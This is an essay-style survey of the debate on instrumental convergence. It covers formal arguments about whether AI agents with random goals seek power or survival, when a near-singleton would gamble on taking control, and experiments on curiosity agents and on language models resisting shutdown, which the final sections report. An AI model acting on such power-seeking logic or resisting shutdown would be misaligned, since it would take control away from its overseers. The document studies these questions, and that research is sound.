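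Sia also tends to keep her present desires, for much the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, as at the fork. This differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible plans than stopping, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play than to stop, other things being equal.

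Killing everyone might not keep Sia's choices open either. Other agents often force decisions on us, so she might have fewer choices to make in a universe without them. People's responses to an attack would also be hard to predict, so attacking them could leave a lot to chance.

Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone naming a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

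A reader of the draft objected that the even odds apply to complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. In the reader's example, 1,000 numbers describe the world, and Sia can adjust them over a million time steps. She could first improve her technology to make later adjustments more powerful. Almost all the best plans could therefore begin with better technology, even though any two complete plans might be equally likely.

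Gallow replied that there might be more plans of that kind, but that they also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader then considered a fully predictable world where the number of choices stayed the same, so neither bias applied. In that world, better technology only made each later adjustment ten times larger.

The reader seems right about plans and first steps. At the fork, A and C are equally likely to be the best end state, but going right is three times as likely to be best as going left. But the example assumes that Sia can improve her technology without giving up much that she wants, which isn't true of the AI fetching milk.

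### When one position gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, partly defends the link between goals and power against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. Like Gallow, he treats the agent's goals as random, but he assumes less about them. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that every utility function is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

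Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can choose to do nothing, as a dead one does, or do something else.

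Gallow warned that defining power as an ability to achieve one's ends without drawbacks makes the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first results are mathematically elementary, but replies that they still show when an agent would make sacrifices or take risks for power, and that they cover survival and information as special cases.

But real choices usually close off some options while opening others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In one, it can rule out any outcome it likes, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the chance of any outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the rest. The better position depends on whether the agent is easy to please:

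| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything except one terrible outcome (0 for that, 1 for the rest) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome (1 for that, 0 for the rest) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which position it will prefer. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals are likely to choose.

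Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an AI would do if it had a good chance of controlling everything than if it were one of many rivals, since pursuing power among rivals is risky and may rule out things like a quiet private life.

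Even then, the attempt has to be worth the risk. Suppose complete control is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 0.2 without seizing power, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If it already expects 0.99, it needs a chance above 99%. An AI that is doing well by its own standards has little reason to gamble unless it is so capable that it is almost certain to succeed, as an agent close to becoming a singleton might be.

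One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as would presumably be the case with people and a paperclip maximiser. Tarsney also says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so a bias towards seeking power can matter even if it doesn't guarantee that an agent will do so.

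### Sheep, old ladies and other reasons not to count

Thorstad rejects the counting method itself. His first objection is that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that an AI would want to disempower humanity. An agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales or drink green tea is seeking power as they define it. If an AI already wanted to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would matter a great deal, because people couldn't simply turn it off.

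He also describes changing the count by replacing the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If A at the fork becomes 100 separate dreams and the right path still leads to three end states, the probability that going left is best for a random reward is 100/103, or about 97%.

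Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem now face a dilemma. If they accept this result, designers can solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dreams as much the same, they are no longer treating the number of states as a guide to what agents will do.

A defender could say that we should count only differences that matter for many goals, and that the world outside Dreamland contains far more of these. That is probably true, but it assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need few assumptions.

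Thorstad's third challenge is about rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he isn't lucky to have avoided those values, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made them unlikely. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

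This challenge does the most damage to forecasts based on the theorem. An AI's likely goals depend on how it learns, which the theorem's model leaves out. The theorem would be a reasonable guide if training produced goals almost at random, but a poor one if training usually produced goals close to the intended ones. We can't tell which is true from mathematics alone.

### Goals that can be satisfied

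A limited goal doesn't by itself limit how many resources a maximiser will try to acquire. Suppose the chess machine's goal is to win just one game. Winning is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and it already has a 0.999 chance of winning. Taking over somebody's data centre would raise that chance to 0.9999, adding 0.0009 to the machine's expected utility. A maximiser would therefore take the data centre unless doing so lowered its expected utility by at least that much in some other way. It could then pursue a 0.99999 chance, and even after the game it might use more computers to check that it had really won.

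However, a very small counterweight can now stop it. All the resources in the universe together can't add more than 0.001 to its expected utility. Suppose its chance of failure is 0.001 divided by *r*, the number of units of resources it takes, and that each unit costs it 0.00001. Its expected utility is then

1 − 0.001/*r* − 0.00001*r*

The machine's net gain is highest when it takes ten units (*r* = 10), so it stops there. Facing the same cost, a paperclip maximiser that gains 1 from each unit would take every unit it could reach.

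An agent that is content with a 0.99 chance of success already has what it wants and gains nothing by taking the data centre. Such agents are often called satisficers, because they settle for good enough. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. This matters for satisficers because, if anything that raises the chance of success promotes a goal, taking the data centre promotes the satisficer's goal even though the satisficer has no reason to take it.

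The satisficer has no reason to leave the data centre alone, either. A plan that takes over the planet before playing chess also has at least a 0.99 chance of success. If the agent considers simple plans first and accepts the first one that is good enough, it will probably just play chess. If it picks at random from all acceptable plans, it could do almost anything, including building a maximiser to play the game for it.

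The standard also has to be easy to meet. An agent that wants a 0.99 chance of success and has only 0.6 will keep seeking resources much as a maximiser would. An agent that is easy to please in Tarsney's sense, because it likes nearly every outcome, may still want a lot of power to prevent the few it hates.

### Impatience and side effects

An agent may also care less about rewards the longer it has to wait for them. In Turner and colleagues' model, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets its patience, and a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value. At the fork, the hallway now matters, because the agent has to pass through it before reaching B, C or D. If all the rewards, including the hallway's, are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is best is

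1/2 + γ/4

When γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and compares A with the hallway, so the probability is 50%. It rises to 72.5% when γ is 0.9 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

Impatience has a larger effect on distant resources. If an agent gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, a thousand-year voyage would have to return more than 20,000 times the resources it used to be worthwhile. Such an agent might leave almost all of the universe alone, unlike the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which cares only about final states.

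An impatient agent has less reason to plan a conquest of the galaxy, but it might still be very dangerous on Earth. It also has less reason to look for a slower way to reach its goal that doesn't hurt anyone. Thorstad quotes Russell's example of an AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

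Designers could penalise an agent for its side effects. A tiny penalty stopped the chess machine at ten units, but a paperclip maximiser that gains 1 from each unit would need a penalty of more than 1 per unit. The penalty also has to measure the right thing. An agent penalised only for the resources it takes can still do enormous damage with very few, for example by releasing a virus. If the penalty covers every change in the world, a medical robot loses points for everything its patients do after it has saved their lives.

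An agent could instead have an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any gain, so we could no longer be certain that an agent would choose more power. But he says that if we know nothing about what an agent wants, we should presumably consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion. Designers would have to build in an aversion and check that it was there.

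### Whether anything pursues one goal without limit

Early critics of Omohundro objected that no real system puts unlimited effort into a single goal. A hungry person, for example, won't kill a neighbour to get dinner. Defenders answered that the person is still maximising something, a mixture of having dinner, staying out of prison and having a living neighbour. The critics replied that in this sense even a leaf in the wind is maximising something, so the theory fits every possible behaviour and can't be used to predict what a system will do.

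The defenders are right that a utility function can include restraint. But then an agent would be Omohundro's sociopath only if its utility kept rising as it gained resources and depended little on anything it would damage in taking them. We can't tell whether an agent has such a utility function just from knowing that it is a maximiser.

The usual reason to expect such agents is that designers will make mistakes. Thorstad replies that most mistakes are too small to produce one. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow humanity for tea. To do that, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or so much about something else that the possible gains would outweigh that loss.

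Researchers have found many mistakes of a milder kind. One system was rewarded for raising the top of a red toy brick, which was supposed to make it stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to stand the red brick on its end instead. Another system learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks these systems were too simple for us to learn much from them about an AI trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge.

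He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a capable AI to understand human values. They doubt only that it would act on them. A model's answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a real goal. Researchers can test that behaviour more directly.

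## Whether art, love or conscious life would arise as by-products

An agent might use the resources it acquired to make art, form attachments or run conscious minds if doing so helped it reach its goal. The universe might then contain a great deal of all three, even though the agent valued none of them for its own sake. Something similar has happened once already, since music arose although nothing in evolution aimed at it. Whether it would happen again with a powerful AI depends on what caused art, attachment and consciousness in humans, and on whether the same causes would act on the AI.

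### Omohundro's hope for creativity

In his September 2007 talk, Omohundro hoped that the creativity drive would push AIs in a more human direction. He reasoned that a machine looking for new ways to raise its utility will innovate, particularly if its goals are open-ended. He thought music, love and poetry could arise this way, although they don't seem economically productive. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he considered the drive critical for AIs to show the richness and diversity that people value, and he discussed signalling as an especially rich source of creativity.

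An AI's ability to innovate doesn't by itself imply that it would make music. The chess machine's creativity is a search for anything that wins more games, so we should expect new openings and faster chips. It would write a song only if the song led to more chess, perhaps by persuading an engineer not to unplug it. Love is even less likely to arise as a by-product, because people value being loved partly for being cared about for their own sake, and a machine that behaves lovingly in order to play chess doesn't care about them in that way.

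Omohundro was gloomier two months later, when he listed art and love among the things that might disappear. He thought the danger was greatest if more efficient agents could take over from less efficient ones. He also said AIs won't be altruistic unless people build altruism into them.

### Displays and their audiences

The signalling account explains why living things do so much that looks useless. The standard example is the peacock's tail. Straffon explains in *The Peacock Fallacy* (2021) that the tail makes the bird less agile and easier for predators to notice. A peacock that thrives despite this handicap is probably a good mate, so peahens prefer it. Their sons then inherit the tail, and their daughters inherit the preference.

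The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller sees art as a signal of the same kind, one that shows its maker's fitness, and finds similar ideas in Darwin, Nietzsche and the economist Thorstein Veblen. Omohundro drew on a related book, Tor Nørretranders's *The Generous Man*, which applies the idea to altruism. On this view, people who create beautiful artworks, give money away or save others from burning buildings become more attractive to the opposite sex, and everyone else benefits too.

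Displays can win allies as well as mates. Suppose an alliance is worth 5 units of resources to any agent that gets one, but others want only strong allies and can't see who is strong. An extravagant display uses up 2 units for a strong agent and 8 for a weak one. The strong agent gains 5 − 2 = 3 by displaying, while the weak one would lose 3, so only strong agents display and others can trust the signal. Now suppose an inspector can establish an agent's strength for a fee of 0.1 units. A strong agent then gains 4.9 by being inspected and no longer has a reason to display.

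In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) doubted that signalling would preserve play or consciousness among advanced minds, partly because such minds might be able to inspect each other directly. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Software should be even easier to inspect than a borrower. For example, the paperclip maximiser that bargained with its programmers did so by making its code easier to read.

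Bostrom had two other reasons. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and a mind that reproduces by copying itself doesn't need a mate. The displays that survive may also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth. He accepted that future minds might still use costly signals, but said it was an open question whether these would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

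Signalling is useful only if the audience doesn't already know what the signal conveys and its response matters to the sender. A singleton has no rivals to impress or allies to win. It may have needed people's trust on its way to power, and may have written good poems to get it, but it has no reason to write more once their trust makes no difference. Its distant colonies might need to reassure each other, though they could do so by comparing copies of their code. So signalling might produce some art in a society of many AIs that can't inspect each other's workings, but an AI that has taken control of everything is among the least likely to make art for this reason.

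People make art even without an audience because the love of art, like the taste for sugar, persists when it no longer serves its original use. A maximiser can calculate which means serve its goal, so it doesn't need to love them. If its training happened to give it a love of music anyway, there might be music everywhere, but music would then be one of its final goals and not a by-product of its drives.

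### When exploration stops paying

Curiosity may seem a more reliable source of richness, because any agent that learns has to try new things. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that human boredom is a signal that helps people choose between an activity with known benefits and an untried one that might be better. If every intelligent agent faces this choice, perhaps they all get bored, and a universe run by one would have at least some variety.

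Yudkowsky rejected this in his essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would do most damage to the future. People don't tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if a few pixels change colour. They want a steady supply of activities that teach them something, and they want this novelty for itself, whereas a paperclip maximiser would explore only to make more paperclips later.

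A small calculation shows the difference. An agent has one known activity that yields a reward of 0.80 per step and an endless supply of untried ones. Each untried activity yields a fixed reward per step, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which the agent learns by trying it once.

An untried activity yields an average reward of 0.50, so the agent gives up 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average by trying it. There is a 20% chance that the activity yields more than 0.80, in which case it exceeds 0.80 by 0.10 on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 for every later step, so the trial is worthwhile if more than 0.30 / 0.02 = 15 steps remain after it.

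If the agent already has an activity that pays 0.99, a trial costs 0.49 on average. The chance of finding something better is now 1%, and the average improvement is 0.005, so the gain is only 0.00005 a step. More than 9,800 later steps must remain. In general, if the known activity pays *m*, with *m* above 0.5, the number of later steps must be greater than

(2*m* − 1) / (1 − *m*)²

Each success raises *m*, which makes the next trial harder to justify, while the time left to benefit from any improvement gets shorter. A very long life delays the end of exploration but doesn't prevent it. With a trillion steps ahead, the agent should keep searching until its best activity is within about a millionth of the maximum. That takes about a million trials on average, or a millionth of its life. It then repeats that activity for the remaining steps.

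Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximiser to begin by putting a lot of resources into science, engineering and the search for better methods. As further thought brought smaller and smaller improvements, it would think less and manufacture more, always using the best method it had found. It might also learn most of what it needed by reasoning, without trying many things out.

Some readers replied that boredom is useful to any agent in a largely unexplored world, so an efficient optimiser would have it too. That is true of the early period, which might last a long time and include remarkable discoveries. Exploration also continues if the world keeps changing. If the payoffs in the example changed every 1,000 steps, the agent would make about thirty trials after each change and then settle down again. But rivals and accidents cause much of the change an agent faces, and a singleton would try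 to get rid of both.

How much variety an agent produces depends more on its goal than on how long it lives. A machine whose goal is to prove new theorems has to keep producing something new, because an old proof doesn't count. A chess machine is an intermediate case, and whether its universe counts as varied depends on how closely one looks. Yudkowsky imagined a conscious chess program that never felt bored, since every game was different, until it could watch its own code and saw the same few routines running again and again.

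Other readers suspected that the standard was Yudkowsky's own. Plenty of people are happy to win the same way year after year, and some play the same racing game thousands of times, so they may well need less novelty than he thought. But these people enjoy the repetition, and nothing in the calculation above gives the agent any enjoyment. Researchers can build AI agents that seek novelty for its own sake, but they do it by rewarding novelty directly.

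### Competition without leisure

If many agents share the universe, competition may remove whatever doesn't help them compete. Bostrom examined this possibility in a 2004 paper. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has a long record of producing better things and will probably continue to do so. He pointed out that this record is weak evidence because even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before producing anyone able to wonder about it, everyone who did wonder would look back on an unbroken run of success.

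In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport once did no harm to people's chances of leaving descendants, or even improved them. In future, the fittest minds may be those that do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom thought people find this hard to believe because they live in an unusual period. Humans don't try very hard to reproduce, or men would queue up to donate to sperm banks. Children also take many years to grow up. The economy has therefore been able to grow faster than the population, and average incomes have risen.

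Neither brake applies to uploads, which are minds transferred from brains to computers. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy is already an adult. Suppose the number of uploads doubles every week while the economy doubles every year. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads, but the economy has grown by only about 14%, so average income has fallen to about 1/900 of its starting level. Income would keep falling until uploads earned barely enough to keep running, and any that spent part of their income on poetry would have less left for making copies.

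In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds themselves disappear. Uploads find that they can buy arithmetic from a specialist module more cheaply than they can do it themselves. They then buy language, and finally hire an executive module to run their personal lives. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads that insist on doing everything themselves, leaving an economy of modules and vast networks of modules. Few people think a corporation is conscious over and above its employees, and perhaps nothing in this economy would be conscious either. Bostrom described it as a rich, technologically advanced but uninhabited society, with "nobody there to benefit".

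He returned to the subject ten years later in his book *Superintelligence*, where he called such a society a Disneyland without children. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an extract, considers the case in which the workers are still conscious. He warned readers not to ask whether they themselves would be happy to work constantly and never see their families again, because these workers might have very different minds. Competition would favour whichever feelings went with the best work, so contentment or fear would spread if the workers who felt it made slightly fewer mistakes.

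The blogger Scott Alexander turned this kind of argument into a general theory in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). One of his examples is an island of rats that have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, a group of rats gives up art to spend more time looking for food. The others have to do the same or starve, so art disappears from the island even though no rat wanted that.

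In Carlsmith's summary of the logic, power decides who wins a competition and is compatible with any values, so whenever an agent can trade some goodness for more power, doing so makes it more likely to win. Alexander lists what would be lost: "Art, science, love, philosophy, consciousness itself, the entire bundle."

Carlsmith points out that the conclusion depends on facts as well as logic. Some kinds of goodness may hardly hurt a competitor, or may even help, as honesty helps a trader who wants repeat customers. Minds more intelligent than ours may also be better at agreeing to avoid ruinous competition. If the rats could make a binding agreement about how many young to have, they could keep their art. Another way out, as with Shulman's patient colonists, is to postpone the art until the race is over.

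Bostrom did not claim that either of his scenarios would happen. He also distinguished two ways in which agents that value happiness and leisure could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without falling in number while their share of the total shrank, like the paperclip maker that grew by 9% a period when its rival grew by 10%. A universe in which happy people owned a trillionth of everything could still contain more happy people than have ever lived. However, Bostrom doubted that they could hold off their competitors forever.

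He and Alexander recommended much the same remedy, a singleton that would stop the competition, which Alexander called a gardener. In earlier arguments, this kind of agent was the main danger, and both men knew that the remedy has risks. Alexander wrote that perfect coordination from above risks producing another Stalin. A singleton can support art without losing out to competitors, but nothing makes it do so, and one whose only goal is paperclips would not.

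### Unaligned AIs that might be worth having

Some writers ask whether an AI not aligned with human goals might be valuable in its own right, apart from whether it would produce things humans recognise as valuable.

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between an AI whose welfare matters and one that would be a good successor, meaning one it would be reasonable to hand the universe to. An AI's welfare can easily matter without making it a good successor. Most people think it would be wrong to torture a conscious paperclip maximiser, but they wouldn't therefore leave it the galaxy. He worried that sympathy for AIs that seem to have feelings would lead people to confuse the two questions.

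Christiano still thought that some unaligned AIs might be good successors, and that finding out which was an important problem in moral philosophy. An alien species that evolved on another planet would not share human goals exactly, but many people would much rather see it inherit the universe than see paperclips there. One of his suggestions was, roughly, to look for AIs that would treat humans well if their positions were reversed. An agent with only the three drives would fail this demanding test, because it would keep humans only while they were useful.

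Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues in essays on the Effective Altruism Forum that a future shaped by unaligned AIs may be less bleak than the paperclip example suggests. He thinks sophisticated agents that plan, learn and deal with other agents are likely to be conscious, whatever their goals. He also thinks they would probably have rich and varied preferences, partly because they learn from human writing. If satisfying preferences is good in itself, a civilisation of such AIs would contain a lot of good.

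He adds that most humans spend their money on things like houses, clothes and holidays, not on creating as much happiness as possible, and that the happiness of the people who make these things is largely a side effect. So much of the value in a future run by humans would also be a by-product, and it isn't obvious that such a future would contain more value than one run by AIs.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human control guarantees a wonderful future. But humans care about some conscious beings for their own sake, starting with themselves and their children, and this limits how far they will pursue efficiency in a way that an agent without such concern would not be limited. Barnett's picture also fits a crowded society of AIs better than a singleton, which might need only one mind and a great many simple machines.

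The claim about preferences also depends on what counts morally. Carlsmith distinguishes an outlook that counts beings with welfare from one that counts anything with preferences, including agents that may feel nothing. Every paperclip is a small success on the second outlook because it satisfies a preference, but on the first it matters only if the maximiser, or someone else, is conscious. Anyone who takes the first outlook therefore needs to know whether consciousness would come with intelligence.

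### Whether consciousness is useful for intelligence

An efficient agent keeps whatever contributes to its goal and discards the rest, as Omohundro's machine deletes memories that will never help it again. What happens to consciousness therefore depends on how it relates to the tasks that minds perform.

Consciousness may be part of how a capable agent plans. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so that what a person sees can guide speech, memory and planning together. Any agent that plans in the real world has to combine information in a similar way. If the theory is right and applies to machines, a maximiser couldn't remove its consciousness without becoming less capable, so even a universe it had turned into paperclips would have contained a conscious being.

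Consciousness might instead be one of several ways to perform the same mental tasks, which evolution reached because of how neurons happen to function. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on this possibility. A self-improving machine might start out conscious and then redesign itself to be faster, losing its consciousness with no reason to notice.

Or consciousness may need something that computers lack. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone probably isn't enough. If so, an AI could do everything a human mind does, and much more, without feeling anything. It might make art and act lovingly, but the universe would still have no conscious beings unless the AI had a reason to keep some alive.

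No existing test can settle whether an AI is conscious. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed deriving a list of features that a conscious system should have from each of the leading scientific theories, then checking AI systems for them. The results can raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, but only as far as one trusts the theories. In early 2026, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the first results of its Digital Consciousness Model, which combines many competing views into a single assessment. In these results, the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and the case against much simpler programs was far stronger.

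Findings about present systems are weak evidence about a self-improving maximiser, because people built those systems to imitate human writing, and a maximiser would redesign itself for its own purposes. These findings still make it hard to be confident either way about whether the maximiser would feel anything.

Even if consciousness is useful, an agent needs only as much of it as the job requires. One conscious mind might plan for a whole galaxy while the factories ran without consciousness. If consciousness goes with learning and handling the unexpected, it might also decline over time, because the agent in the exploration example has almost nothing left to learn after the first millionth of its life. People experience a mild version of this when they drive a familiar road and remember nothing of the journey.

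Useful consciousness would not have to be pleasant. Pain is useful to animals because it makes them stop what they are doing, and suffering workers might serve a maximiser as well as happy ones. It would then treat them as egg farmers treat hens, improving their lives only when that increased production.

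## What AI systems built so far show

No AI built so far could keep conscious workers for what they produce, but researchers have built small agents that pursue something close to one of Omohundro's drives for its own sake. Since 2025, several groups have also tested whether language models protect themselves or acquire resources without being asked. These experiments can't settle what a maximiser would do, but they give some evidence about whether real agents treat the drives as means or as ends.

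### Agents that want only surprise

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for something outside itself, such as points in a game. A curiosity reward pays it for being wrong about what will happen next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, defined curiosity as the error in an agent's predictions of what its own actions will do. At each step, the agent receives

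reward = −log P(what it sees next | what it sees now, its action)

P is the probability that the agent's predictor gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is zero if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. The predictor learns from its errors, so the reward in a familiar place shrinks and the agent moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with a curiosity reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games, *Super Mario Bros.* and a robot ant. In the main experiments the agents got no reward for their game scores. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the game's objective. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score highly just by trying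 to stay alive.

One version of the curious agent scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both players in the table-tennis game *Pong*, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

The agents also avoided dying, although they weren't rewarded for staying alive. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This illustrates Omohundro's argument on a small scale, since self-preservation was a means to a different goal, though the same agents would have had a reason to die if death had led somewhere new.

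Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so well because people designed the games. Designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent looking for novelty often collects points on the way. In some games, novelty and points didn't go together, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one. The universe wasn't designed like a game, so the most surprising things in it may not be worth having.

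The researchers showed how a curiosity reward can go wrong by putting a television in a maze. The maze had nine rooms, with the goal in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Whenever an agent changed the channel, the television showed a random one, which surprised the agent but taught it nothing. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

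Those agents had a second reward that could draw them away from the screen. With curiosity as its only reward, an agent would keep watching even if it predicted as well as possible. If there are 1,000 equally likely channels, the next one is unpredictable, so each change would always give the agent about 10 bits of reward. A very capable agent with this goal might fill the universe with random noise and watch it. Like winning at chess, this would be a non-material purpose that few people would value.

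### Agents that want only control

Empowerment is closer to the drive to acquire resources, because it measures how much control an agent has over its future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state:

empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of I(A; S′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the agent's current state, A is its next action or series of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. I(A; S′ | *s*) is the average number of bits someone would learn about the agent's actions by seeing where it ended up. The maximum is over all possible *p*(*a*), the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

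In a predictable world, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. Suppose an agent in a room of 5 by 5 squares can stay put or move one square at each step, but not diagonally, and looks two steps ahead. From a corner it can reach 6 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. From the centre it can reach 13, so its empowerment is about 3.7 bits. If someone switches it off, it can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0.

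An agent that wanted only the most empowered position would therefore avoid being switched off, walk to the middle of the room and stay there. It would keep as many options open as possible and never use them, like the owner who keeps the last star unburnt. It would have little interest in the random television, because it controls whether the channel changes but not which channel appears.

The curious agent and the empowered one both have a purpose, because their designers trained each on a chosen reward. They are evidence that a drive can become a final goal. They don't show that an agent without a goal would adopt one of the drives, or that agents with other goals would gradually come to want only curiosity or control, as Land's view would suggest.

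The language-model agents that researchers have studied since 2025 are harder to interpret. Developers train them first on human writing and then, in many cases, reward them for successful answers or actions. Users usually give them a task as well. If such an agent resists shutdown, it might be trying to finish its task, imitating behavior it learned from human writing, or protecting itself for its own sake.

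### Whether training on tasks strengthens the drives

If instrumental goals come from pursuing an objective, more training on an objective might make them stronger. Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. It has 76 prompts covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. In one, the AI is told it is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and asked for its plans, including any steps people might not notice. Another model judges whether each reply shows the behaviour.

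Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used this test in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers had released copies saved at many stages, and the researchers tested 16 of them. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems.

| Stage of training | Replies judged to show instrumental behaviour, out of 76 |
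| --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 19 (25%) |
| After learning which of two answers is better | 29 (38%) |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 (46%) |
| Step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| Final model | 9 (12%) |

The behaviour became more common at first and then fell below its starting level. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 36% before these later stages to 22% at the end. So reinforcement learning doesn't always steadily strengthen the drives. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to pursue resources or survival.

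The exact rates are less certain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut replies off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might run out of space before it proposed anything. That could lower its score without changing what it would do. All of these replies also only describe behaviour, and a model may act differently when it has tools.

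### Finishing the quiz

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known test with tools, which began in 2025 and covered more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, a model had to solve a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

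*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests of whether AI models resist being shut down. With no instruction about how to treat the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When instructed to allow it, o3 resisted in 2% of trials, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. When the researchers added that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

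Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained much of the result. The models were told to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen, but not which mattered more. In some of its written reasoning, Gemini treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers either explained exactly how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown.

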